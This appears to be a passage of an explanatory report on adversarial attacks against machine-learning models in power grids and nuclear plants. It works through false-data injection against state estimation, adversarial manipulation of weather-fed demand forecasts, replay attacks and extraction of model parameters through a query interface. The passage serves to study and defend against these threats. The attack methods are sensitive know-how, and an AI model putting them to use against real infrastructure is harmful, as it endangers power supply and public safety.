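A power grid operator must keep generation equal to demand at every moment without overloading any line. To do this, control-room staff rely on an estimate of the network's current condition, calculated from meter readings, and a forecast of electricity demand over the coming hours. An attacker who supplies false meter readings or weather data can make either result wrong, even though the software runs as its developers intended.

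### Where grid operators use machine learning

Forecasting is among the most established uses of AI in power grids. Utilities use AI to predict demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, as Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, operators in the United States and elsewhere also use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. An audit in New York found a risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

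Fast power-flow models are mostly at the trial stage. A power-flow calculation works out how much power each line will carry for a given pattern of generation and demand. Conventional software solves the physical equations for each case, while a learned model approximates the answer after training on many cases. In a planning trial at Southern California Edison, a learned model processed a year of hourly data for more than 100 circuits in under three minutes, according to an announcement in the Los Angeles Times, *ThinkLabs AI Teams with Southern California Edison to Explore AI-Powered Solutions* (2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory is developing another to screen places where data centres could connect to the grid. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, the laboratory's chief AI scientist reports speedups of up to 1,000 times. In Germany, a publicly funded project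 is testing learned grid models and state estimation with five grid operators, according to POWER Magazine's *AI-Powered Grid Management*.

Most of these are planning tools. Engineers have time to check a connection study before anyone builds anything, but an error in a live estimate can affect the operator's next instruction.

The evidence that control centres use learned models to detect attacks is weaker. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *HKD-ACPA* that control centres increasingly adopt them, but they cite only research papers for this. Automatic control by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is also still at the research stage. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a significant gap between test grids and real ones.

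### How an operator estimates the state of the grid

The best-known attack on grid data needs no machine learning at all. Engineers model a grid as a set of junctions, called buses, joined by lines. The alternating voltage at each bus rises and falls like a wave, and the wave at one bus runs slightly ahead of the wave at another. The phase angle θ measures this lead. In a simplified model called DC power flow, the power on the line from bus i to bus j is

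p_ij = y_ij (θ_i − θ_j)

where y_ij is a constant for that line. The angles therefore determine every flow.

The control centre has noisy meter readings and has to work back to the angles. This is state estimation. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relationship as

z = Hx + e

where z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknown angles and e lists the meter errors. The matrix H converts angles into flows and depends on the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The estimate x̂ is the set of angles that fits the readings best, with accurate meters counting for more.

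Grids have more meters than unknowns, so the readings are redundant, and a broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others. The standard check uses the residual, z − Hx̂, the difference between the readings z and the flows Hx̂ implied by the estimate. If its size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the software reports bad data.

### An example with three lines

Suppose three buses form a triangle and every line constant is 1. Bus 3 is the reference, with an angle of zero, and buses 1 and 2 have angles of 0.10 and 0.06. Line A runs from bus 1 to bus 3 and carries 0.10. Line B runs from bus 2 to bus 3 and carries 0.06. Line C runs from bus 1 to bus 2 and carries the difference, 0.04. The flow on A equals the sum of the flows on B and C, whatever the angles are.

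The table compares the true readings with two attempts to raise the reading on line A by 0.03.

| | True readings | A raised alone | A and C raised together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Line B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Line C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Estimated angles | 0.10 and 0.06 | 0.12 and 0.07 | 0.13 and 0.06 |
| Size of residual | 0 | 0.017 | 0 |

When the attacker raises A alone, no pair of angles fits all three readings. The closest pair misses each by 0.01, which gives a residual of 0.017. If the meters are typically off by 0.005, ordinary measurement errors would push the residual above about 0.01 only one time in twenty, so the check would probably detect the change. When the attacker raises A and C together, a different pair of angles fits the readings perfectly, so the residual is zero even though the estimate is wrong.

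Liu and colleagues proved that this works for a grid of any size. The attacker picks the error c that the estimate should contain and adds a = Hc to the readings. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the same as before. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones do too. In the example c is (0.03, 0), so Hc adds 0.03 to A, nothing to B and 0.03 to C.

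The operator now believes that line A carries 30 per cent more than it does, and might cut back a generator unnecessarily. The attacker could instead lower the readings to hide a real overload.

This is an ordinary integrity violation, since somebody changed data without permission. The residual check worked as intended but found nothing, because it was designed to detect faulty meters, whose errors are unlikely to match a column of H.

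### What the attacker has to know and control

In simulations on a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could usually put a chosen error into one chosen angle by falsifying the readings of 10 meters. But the attacker needs H to work out which 10 readings to change and by how much. In an extended version of the article, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that a grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and that up-to-date information about it is normally available only in control centres. Many of the meters are in physically protected substations. An attacker could instead change the readings on their way to the estimator, but that requires access to the network or its computers.

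An operator can rule out the attack by protecting some of the meters. In the triangle, an attacker who controls only one meter cannot carry it out, because a single false flow breaks the balance between A, B and C, but an attacker who controls any two can always succeed. The operator therefore has to protect two of the three meters, which are enough to determine both angles. The same rule applies to larger grids. A 300-bus grid has 299 unknown angles, so full protection in this model takes at least 299 well-chosen meters.

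Independent measurements help in the same way. Suppose bus 1 also has a meter that measures the total power entering the grid there and reads 0.14. The false readings on lines A and C add up to 0.20, and this mismatch exposes the attack unless the attacker falsifies that meter as well. A phasor measurement unit, which measures the angle directly, would read 0.10 at bus 1, compared with the estimate of 0.13.

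The proof also depends on the DC model. Real alternating-current flows are not a linear function of the angles, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack computed from the simplified model may have limited effect on a large grid.

Later research has reduced what the attacker needs to know. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, assume an attacker who has no map of the grid and sees only the sensors they already control. From past readings, the attacker estimates how power varies with voltage and angle at those sensors. The attacker then trains two neural networks, one to generate false readings and the other to distinguish them from genuine ones. A penalty discourages readings that break the estimated relationships.

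Islam and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 300-bus grid with a nonlinear estimator and a year of real hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator. They let the attacker control 10, 30, 60 or 100 per cent of the sensors. On average across these four cases, the false readings got past ten learned detectors 84 per cent of the time and the standard residual test 83 per cent of the time. The readings distorted the control centre's estimate of where the load was by 22 per cent on the study's measure.

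An 84 per cent success rate may still be too low for an attacker who needs the false readings to go undetected for long. If detection were independent from one hourly set of readings to the next, fewer than 2 per cent of attacks would go undetected for a whole day. Readings an hour apart are similar, so the true share is probably higher. The attacker also still needs write access to the sensors, and knowing less about the grid doesn't make that access easier to get.

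### Attacks on learned detectors

Researchers proposed learned detectors partly because the residual check misses well-constructed false data. A learned detector looks for patterns that are rare in genuine readings, but an attacker can search for inputs that it misclassifies, using the same optimisation as in the ballot attack. A printer can change each pixel of a ballot separately, whereas grid readings have to agree with one another, as the *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) points out. The report adds that the change made to fool the detector must not cancel the harm the attacker intended.

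*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) expresses the constraint as δ = Hd, where δ is the further change the attacker adds to fool the detector. The total change is then Hc + Hd = H(c + d), which still passes the residual check. In the triangle, the attacker can then adjust two numbers instead of three.

Ren and colleagues studied a detector with a different task, identifying which transmission lines an attacker had sabotaged. Their attacker disconnects or alters lines, blocks the readings from the affected area and falsifies a few readings from neighbouring buses. The attacker knows the local layout and has intercepted some of the detector's past outputs. The attacker uses these outputs to train a surrogate model, and so does not need to query the real detector during the attack. The tests used simulated grids with 30 and 118 buses,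 and the attacker could change up to nine readings by at most 25 per cent each.

On the 30-bus grid, the detector initially found every sabotaged line in 258 of the 1,000 test cases. The false readings made it miss at least one line in 74 per cent of these cases. They also raised the share of intact lines that it reported as sabotaged from 5 to 50 per cent, which could send repair crews to the wrong places. On the 118-bus grid, the attack hid at least one line in 46 per cent of the cases where the detector had initially found them all. Random changes under the same limits hid a line in about 25 per cent of cases on both grids, so part of the effect comes from the detector's general fragility. Even without false readings, the detector missed 30 per cent of the sabotaged lines on the 30-bus grid.

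Ren and colleagues suggest hiding or rounding the detector's confidence scores, which would make it harder to train a surrogate. They also suggest authenticating the readings from the most influential neighbouring buses and combining the detector with a check that the readings obey the power-flow equations. The study did not measure effects on electricity supply.

### Attacks on stability classifiers and voltage controllers

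After a short circuit, the voltage in a grid may recover within seconds or collapse. In *QSTAformer*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict which will happen from the first fraction of a second of measurements, so that the operator can take emergency action in time. On a simulated 39-bus grid, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then altered the voltage readings by 1 to 5 per cent of the normal voltage, in both white-box and grey-box attacks.

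Accuracy fell to about 20 per cent under one of the grey-box attacks and collapsed completely under two other methods. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, so the attacks were steering the classifier towards the wrong one. If it wrongly predicted recovery, the operator would get no warning. Li and colleagues did not simulate what would happen next. Adversarial training brought accuracy under attack back to about 95 per cent.

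A grid controller acts directly on its inputs, so false readings can make it take the wrong actions. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller to keep voltages within 5 per cent of normal on a simulated 123-bus local network with 20 solar installations. The controller adjusted inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries once an hour. A white-box attacker could alter each voltage reading by up to 10 per cent of the normal voltage. Over 50 simulated days, the attack raised the number of times a voltage went outside the limits from 650 to 5,437.

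That change is large enough for the attacker to report the lowest acceptable voltage (0.95) as the highest (1.05). The controller was also unreliable without an attack, with about one violation every two hours.

Adversarial training removed the violations, and the controller also scored slightly better on unaltered data. But the result depends on which attack the developers train against. A controller trained against a simpler, one-step attack still allowed 257 violations when Chung and Zhang used the stronger attack. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested a new attack designed to beat the defence.

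### Misleading a demand forecast through the weather

All the attacks described so far require access to the grid's own measurements. Demand forecasts also depend on temperature, which utilities often get from outside weather services over the internet. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) studied an attacker who can alter this data but doesn't know the forecasting model's parameters or anything about the grid.

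They tried two methods. In one, the attacker trains a surrogate on historical data and computes the changes on that. In the other, the attacker queries the real forecaster, raising one temperature slightly and then lowering it, to see how the forecast f responds:

∂f/∂x_k ≈ [f(x + δe_k) − f(x − δe_k)] / 2δ

Here x holds the inputs, δ is a small step and e_k selects a single temperature. The attacker repeats this for every temperature to estimate the gradient, then moves each temperature in the direction that raises or lowers the forecast.

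The team trained three kinds of neural network on real Swiss demand, which mostly ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts. Their average errors were between 1.5 and 1.7 per cent. When the attacker could change temperatures by up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit (2.2 degrees Celsius), the errors rose to 9–13 per cent. Even changes of at most 1 degree Fahrenheit (about half a degree Celsius) moved some hourly forecasts by more than 500 megawatts. Such a small temperature change would be unlikely to affect real demand that much, so the attack probably exploits quirks in what the model has learned. Comparing the model's forecast with one from a simpler model might expose the error.

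Chen and colleagues simulated the effects of the errors on a system of seven generators. Each day the operator used the forecast to decide which generators to start, with a reserve of 3 per cent of expected demand. When forecasts were too high, the operator ran unneeded generators. On some days the extra cost reached four or five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000, or roughly a fifth of the cost of a normal day. Forecasts that were too low did more harm, because the operator had to cut off some customers. Over ten simulated weeks, this happened on 27 per cent of days with the surrogate method and 31 per cent with the query method.

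The surrogate test favours the attacker because the surrogate was trained on the same data as the real forecaster. Chen and colleagues say that training it on different data, or less data, could weaken the attack.

Other researchers have attacked forecasts of solar and wind power. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) cites a study in which wind forecasts were most vulnerable at high wind speeds. It also cites one in which false forecasts of inertia (the grid's resistance to sudden changes in frequency) significantly raised operating costs. *Mind the Intention* (2026) covers backdoors in forecasting models for local networks.

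The weather attack leaves the utility's own files and model unaltered and changes data that its staff may not control. A digital signature from the weather service would reveal tampering in transit. If the attacker had broken into the service itself, the signature would not help, and the utility would need a second weather source or its own thermometers.

### How much error a grid can absorb

All of these results come from simulations, and none of the studies reports such an attack on a working grid. In the best-known cases of hackers cutting off power, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, the attackers opened circuit breakers. An intruder who can rewrite readings inside many substations may have similarly direct ways to cut power. The weather attack is more worrying in this respect because it needs no access to the grid.

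A wrong state estimate contributed to a large blackout in August 2003, without any attacker. The blackout affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The joint US–Canadian investigation found that the regional coordinator's state estimator had been ineffective for much of that afternoon because it had incorrect data about a line.

One objection to the simulated results is that grids are built to tolerate errors. Forecasts are never exactly right, so operators keep spare generating capacity ready. If demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and generators that measure the frequency themselves respond automatically, whatever the forecast was. Protective relays disconnect a line when its current becomes dangerous. They use local measurements, so a false state estimate or forecast does not affect them.

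Control room staff may also notice that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues expected that experienced operators might identify the anomalies their attack causes. Chen and colleagues' simulation did not include this possibility, because the operator chose the generators a day ahead and could not start another when demand turned out higher. A real operator would see demand running 10 per cent above the forecast in the early morning and could start more generators or buy power from neighbours before the peak. The simulated result of power cuts on 27–31 per cent of days is therefore better read as an upper estimate for that system.

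However, reserves are sized for ordinary errors, which partly cancel out. Suppose a region has 25 equal districts, each with a forecast that is typically wrong by 2 per cent. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the whole region is 2/√25, or 0.4 per cent. If an attacker alters a weather feed that all 25 forecasters use and pushes every forecast down by 2 per cent, the regional error is the full 2 per cent. A reserve of 1 per cent would usually cover the independent errors but not the attack. In the Swiss simulation, a 3 per cent reserve at a demand of 8,000 megawatts is 240 megawatts, while the attack could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts.

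Automatic relays can keep a power shortage from damaging equipment or spreading by disconnecting parts of the grid, but they cannot supply the missing power. Human judgement may also become a weaker safeguard as operators rely more on software. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". In RAND's simulations of a grid with several operators, performance began to decline as more of them adopted AI, because the others struggled to respond to the adopters' unexpected decisions.

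A grid has the least room for error when restarting after a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a 123-bus local network that operators restore as four separate islands, each supplied by solar panels, batteries or similar sources. The restoration plan uses demand forecasts, and the attacker can query the forecasting model and alter its weather data. In one island, changing four weather entries made the plan fail at its second stage and left 81 per cent of the load without power. In a second island, six altered entries left 22 per cent of the load unrestored, and in a third, eight left 1 per cent unrestored. The fourth island recovered completely.

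An error of less than 1 per cent caused the failure in the worst-hit island. In a run with eight altered entries, the plan expected a load of 2,822 kilowatts but the real load was 2,844, and the units that balance the island could not raise their output quickly enough to cover the difference. Even without an attack, Chen and colleagues' forecasters had larger average errors for a whole country, and forecasts for a small area are usually less accurate. A plan with so little margin might therefore fail on an ordinary day. Chao and colleagues did not address this possibility, because they assumed that the forecast was accurate until the attacker changed it. They recommend that other sources supply more of the power in the early stages, so that the balancing units keep spare capacity for later ones.

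## Nuclear plants: protecting operation as well as data

Nuclear plant operators keep the computers that run a reactor separate from the ones their office staff use. US regulations also require them to protect the operation of equipment as well as the data covered by the triad. Engineers now want learned models to exchange data with reactors continuously, which would weaken this separation. The few published experiments suggest that false sensor readings can cause large errors in some of these models.

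### The infection at Kudankulam

A plant's business network carries email, payroll and work orders. Its control system, a type of operational technology, adjusts pumps, valves and control rods during normal operation. A separate safety system shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Some operators leave an air gap, meaning no connection, between the business network and these two systems. Others install a data diode, a device that sends readings to the business network but physically cannot carry anything back.

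Kudankulam, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, is the country's largest nuclear plant. On 4 September 2019 India's computer emergency response team noticed malware on a computer there and told the operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India. The public heard about it in late October, when a security researcher wrote on Twitter that someone had gained domain controller-level access (a domain controller is the server that manages a network's accounts). The plant called this false, according to POWER's *Malware Discovered at Nuclear Plant in India*, and its officials insisted that nobody outside could reach its systems. The operator confirmed the infection a day later, as The Hindu's *NPCIL admits malware attack at Kudankulam Nuclear Power Plant* reported.

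Security researchers identified the malware as a version of Dtrack, which POWER describes as the work of Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit. Dtrack collects information and does not damage machinery. In November a minister told parliament that the malware had reached only the internet-connected administrative network, and that the control system was not connected to any outside network, according to World Nuclear News' *Kudankulam cyberattack no threat to plant operations, minister confirms*.

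The intrusion was therefore an ordinary breach of confidentiality, and the separation held, though these accounts of how far the intruder got come from the operator and the government. Morgan Lewis' *India's Largest Nuclear Power Plant Endures Cyberattack* (2019) quotes a statement in which the plant called its critical systems "air-gapped and impossible to hack". That claim went further than the evidence allowed, because one intruder's failure to cross an air gap doesn't show that nobody can.

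### Stuxnet and the replay of normal readings

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. An enrichment plant makes reactor fuel but contains no reactor. The worm could spread on USB sticks, so it could reach computers that had no internet connection. Once it reached the industrial controllers it targeted, it changed the speed of the centrifuges' motors. It also recorded readings from normal operation and played them back, so operators saw nothing wrong while the machines were failing.

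The playback is called a replay attack. The recording already satisfies the plant's equations because the plant produced it, whereas the false grid readings described earlier had to be calculated. Dahm, Theos and colleagues at Purdue University cite a 2009 proof by Mo and Sinopoli that, in a system with a linear model, a standard statistical fault detector eventually performs about the same during a replay as it does with no attack.

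Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence called watermarking. The control system adds small random variations to its commands, such as a slight change in pump speed, and checks whether the readings respond. Recorded readings reflect earlier variations instead of the current ones. The constant variations make the plant run slightly less efficiently.

### What 10 CFR 73.54 protects

The US cybersecurity rule for nuclear power plants is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, adopted in 2009. It covers digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with the support systems on which these depend. The text in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires a plant to protect them from cyber attacks that would:

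- harm the integrity or confidentiality of data or software
- deny access to systems, services or data
- "adversely impact the operation of systems, networks, and associated equipment"

The first two clauses are close to the triad. The third concerns what the equipment does, whatever has happened to the data.

The difference matters for learned models. Suppose a plant uses one to read maintenance reports and decide which pumps to inspect first. A contractor who is authorized to submit reports writes an accurate report but words it so that the model ranks a worn emergency pump last. Nobody has disclosed or altered any data, and every file is available, but the pump fails when the plant needs it. The third clause would cover this if the regulator regarded the misleading report as a cyber attack, a term that Section 73.54 does not define.

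Arguably, the third clause only names the consequence of the other failures. Stuxnet harmed equipment by changing a controller's program, which violates integrity in its oldest sense. NIST's newer definition of integrity, which covers any deliberate interference that makes a model misperform, would also include the maintenance report. The rule's wording obliges the operator to consider equipment such as the pump as well as data. This shows that a regulator writing for physical plants chose not to rely on a broad reading of "integrity", but it doesn't prove that the triad is too narrow.

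The nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned in 2014 to limit which systems the rule covers, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021), which licenses US plants, refused. A newer rule, section 73.110, is available to plants licensed under the regulations for advanced reactors that the commission completed in March 2026. It repeats the three clauses but sets the level of protection by the consequences of an attack (eCFR, *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*). The main test is whether an attack could cause a release of radioactive material that exceeds set dose limits off the site. A small reactor that could never exceed those limits might therefore need to protect fewer of its computers, even if an attack could stop it from producing power.

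In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed letting applicants for conventional licences choose between the two rules. The commission would also cut about 19 per cent of the security controls from its guide to section 73.54, in order to concentrate on safety and security instead of general computer hygiene.

### AI in working plants and in proposed reactors

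Document search is the least risky use. In 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric began installing a generative search tool at its Diablo Canyon plant in California to help staff find passages in technical records. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the electricity company Exelon has trained a language model on old incident reports to identify how equipment fails. The French reactor builder Framatome and the utility EDF use digital twins to train operators.

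A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine, continuously updated with data from the machine's sensors. It can estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as the temperature deep inside a reactor core, and forecast what will happen next. Theos and colleagues reserve the term for models that also send information back to the machine. They call a model that only receives data a digital shadow, and say this arrangement is typical of isolated nuclear facilities. Most nuclear work on digital twins is still conceptual or limited to non-nuclear test rigs, and researchers have validated only a few twins in operating reactors.

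Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave a broader account in 2026, telling the Indian broadcaster NDTV that nuclear plants already have a lot of AI in design, safety and operations. He did not name any systems. The two accounts are compatible, since AI includes much more than digital twins.

Plans for small modular reactors and the even smaller microreactors go further. Some designers want microreactors to run unattended in remote places, with sensing and control over a communications link. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) describes a control system built from several learned models. One detects malfunctions, another determines whether a component is in a steady state, a third forecasts its behaviour, and a fourth would choose what to do. The researchers left out the fourth,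 but the first three exist on a test rig at the Georgia Institute of Technology, connected to a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor.

### False readings at a research reactor

Purdue's PUR-1 is a research reactor with a fully digital control system and a licensed power of 10 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of a power station's output. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) uses the reactor's records to test a learned detector against replay attacks. The false readings made the reactor appear to be shut down when it was running at high power.

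The detector contains a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in sequence. It uses the last 30 seconds of eight signals to predict the neutron count five seconds ahead. The neutron count indicates the reactor's power. Dahm and colleagues trained the network only on normal operation. They then replaced some of the readings with recordings of real shutdowns, changing one, two or five signals at a time.

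The network's typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0085 on normal data and 0.018 on genuine emergency shutdowns. It rose to 0.16 when the attacker falsified the neutron count alone and to 0.15 when the attacker also falsified its rate of change. The detector raises an alarm when prediction and reading disagree, so the larger error helps it detect attacks. After averaging the errors over 5 and 60 seconds, the detector correctly classified about 93 per cent of the seconds in each attack test.

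For comparison, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 66 per cent, because about a third of the seconds in these tests contained false data. The real detector caught about 81 per cent of the seconds with false data and missed mostly those at the start, before the fake shutdown began. On normal data it raised false alarms in 0.8 per cent of seconds, or about half a minute in every hour. Control-room staff might come to ignore an alarm that is wrong that often.

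The attacker in these tests also knew nothing about the detector and never falsified the three signals that show whether the control rods are moving. When the other five signals were falsified, the attack was detectable because the recorded rod positions changed while the movement signals showed that the rods were still. An attacker who replayed all eight signals would feed the network a recording of a genuine shutdown, which it predicts well, so it might detect only the join between the real data and the recording. Dahm and colleagues did not test this case.

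### False readings in a simulated heat exchanger

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four learned models of a simulated heat-exchanger channel, searching for the readings that would do the most harm. The channel is similar to components proposed for advanced reactors. Each model uses 102 inputs (the speed and temperature of the fluid entering the channel, and the heat arriving at 100 points along the wall) to predict pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. On unaltered data, all four had errors between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent.

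The attack was black-box. Like the genetic algorithm described earlier, it evolved a pool of candidate changes, and it kept every sensor reading within its normal range. One attack took about two minutes on a graphics processor.

| Model | Worst error found | Cases with error above 30% after changing three inputs | Effective number of sensitive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 62.8% | 94.5% | 4.4 |
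| NOMAD | 47.7% | 22.6% | 31.3 |
| MIMONet | 38.3% | 13.1% | 31.9 |
| POD-DeepONet | 37.0% | 25.2% | 1.0 |

The last column measures how concentrated a model's sensitivity is. If s_i is the strength with which the whole prediction responds to input i, the effective number is

d_eff = (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i²

This number equals 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all matter equally. A low number should help an attacker who can change only a few sensors. POD-DeepONet has the lowest number but not the highest error, because it builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the result can be. S-DeepONet has no such limit. It processes the wall readings in order, and changes to the last few have the most effect.

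Some of the error would occur in any model. Roy and colleagues measured how far the prediction moved from the one based on true readings, and even an exact physical calculation would shift if given a false inlet speed. In their examples for two of the models, the attack raised that speed from about 4.5 to 4.8 metres per second, which alone should raise velocities by about 7 per cent and pressure differences by roughly 14 per cent. Errors above 30 per cent are harder to explain this way. Random changes of the same size to three inputs pushed S-DeepONet's error above 30 per cent in only 1 per cent of cases, so its weakness is specific to the inputs that the search found.

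### How thin the evidence is

Neither experiment involved a power reactor or a model that operators rely on. Spirito and Lamb ran 18 attacks on their learned models, some on the training data, some on live readings and some on the models themselves. Before the attacks, the models that recognise steady operation were right at least 98 per cent of the time on live simulator data. Afterwards, Spirito and Lamb compared hand-tuned and automatically tuned models by rating likelihood and impact qualitatively, and found the two about equally at risk.

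*iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes another simulator test, which replaced a cooling-water temperature of about 15°C with 200°C. The false value passed through a physical controller into the digital twin. This shows that the twin accepts what the controller sends it, but a simple range check would reject such a reading.

One reason for the shortage is that operators rarely publish reactor data. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025), a companion to the Purdue study, notes that most nuclear work uses simulated data that is nearly free of noise and gaps. Researchers who want a shared benchmark have turned to other industries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) compares six attacks and five defences on a simulated chemical plant.

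### Why two copies of a model are not two safeguards

Nuclear engineers assume that any single component can fail, so they generally use defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, each able to prevent or limit harm if the one before it fails. Section 73.54 applies the same idea to computers by requiring layered measures to detect an attack, respond to it and recover.

Redundancy means having more than one component for the same task. Suppose a safety channel misses a dangerous condition once in 100 occasions. If two channels fail independently, both miss it once in 10,000. But they may share a cause of failure, such as a flood, a maintenance error or a software bug. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If a share β of each channel's failures comes from such causes, the chance that both fail is approximately

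P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

where p is the chance that one fails. With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, P is about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for independent channels.

Two copies of a trained model have the same parameters, so they give the same answer to the same input. For errors caused by the input, β is 1, and the second copy adds no protection. Even four copies voting on the same false readings would all give the same answer. A second copy still helps if the first computer loses power. Giving each copy its own sensors also helps, but the protection comes from the extra sensors, because the attacker then has to falsify more readings.

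Diversity means using components that work in different ways, so that one cause is less likely to make them all fail. Roy and colleagues' results give this some support. They reused single-input attacks that had succeeded against S-DeepONet. These attacks pushed S-DeepONet's error above 30 per cent in 83 per cent of cases, but pushed the other designs' error above that level in only 2 to 6 per cent.

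Different designs can still share a weakness. For the other three models, every successful single-input attack changed either the inlet speed or the inlet temperature, so an attacker with access to those two sensors could try to mislead all three. All the models also learned from simulations of the same channel, and would probably share any mistake in those simulations. Roy and colleagues did not report searching for one set of readings that fools several designs at once, which an attacker facing a diverse system would look for. A fixed limit on a directly measured temperature adds more diversity than a second neural network, because it involves no training.

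### Regulators on AI

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint, non-binding principles for AI. They advise developers to judge a system by how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. By this standard, a document-search tool needs much less scrutiny than a model that moves control rods. The principles start from existing safety and security engineering and add advice on the role of people, the design of the system around the model, and managing the model throughout its life.

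The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposal does not add to them. Its discussion of cybersecurity covers digital systems in general and includes nothing specific to learned models. Grossi told NDTV that the IAEA would always keep a human expert in the loop when using AI in its inspections, but that promise is not a standard for plants. Roy and colleagues report that the agency has also started coordinated research on AI and digital twins in reactor operation.

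### Whether the separation will last

The main argument that the risk is low is that control and safety systems are isolated. At Kudankulam the malware stayed on the administrative network, and Spirito and Lamb say that spyware found at Germany's Gundremmingen plant did not directly compromise the control systems either. If a plant's safety system has its own sensors, fixed limits and no learned model, a manipulated digital twin may give bad advice or cause an expensive shutdown, but it cannot stop the safety system from acting.

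No US plant has ever filed a notice under the commission's rule on cyber events. This doesn't mean there have been no incidents, because plants have reported incidents through the general safety and security procedures instead.

The argument that automation weakens isolation is that some new systems need two-way communication. A data diode works with a digital shadow, because readings only have to travel outwards, but it cannot work with the twin that Theos and colleagues built for PUR-1, which sends recommended actions back to the reactor, or with a microreactor whose operators are hundreds of kilometres away. NDTV likewise reports that more automation and connectivity give attackers more ways into small modular reactors in general.

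Even a one-way link leaves a path back to the plant if people act on the results. An engineer who reads a digital twin's forecast on an office computer and relays it to the control room by phone also carries any error an attacker introduced across the air gap. Control room staff can check the advice against their instruments, but an unattended reactor has nobody on site to do so.

The harm an intruder can do depends largely on which commands a reactor accepts from outside. If it accepts only a shutdown order, an intruder can cut off the electricity. If it also accepts orders to withdraw control rods, the safety system has to block the dangerous ones.

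## Copying a model through its query interface

Several of the attacks on power grids began with a surrogate copy of the target model. An attacker can get a copy by stealing the file that holds the model's weights. An ordinary customer can also build one from the model's answers, because each answer carries some information about the model's parameters. Companies usually sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs while the parameters stay on the company's servers. Recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from those outputs is called model extraction.

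### Solving for the parameters of a small model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest models that return a probability. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. With two inputs,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Suppose a payment company sells access to a model like this, which estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. A customer who doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b sends three inputs. The customer then takes the log-odds of each answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), which undoes the conversion and gives the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

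| Input (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

At (0, 0) the log-odds equal the bias, so the bias is 0.5. Raising x₁ to 1 adds 2 to the log-odds, so w₁ is 2. Raising x₂ to 1 instead subtracts 1, so w₂ is −1. The customer now has the whole model and can calculate that (1, 1) gives a probability of 0.818 without another query.

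In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that a logistic model with d inputs can be copied with only d + 1 queries. They tested extraction on Amazon's and BigML's machine-learning services, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested.

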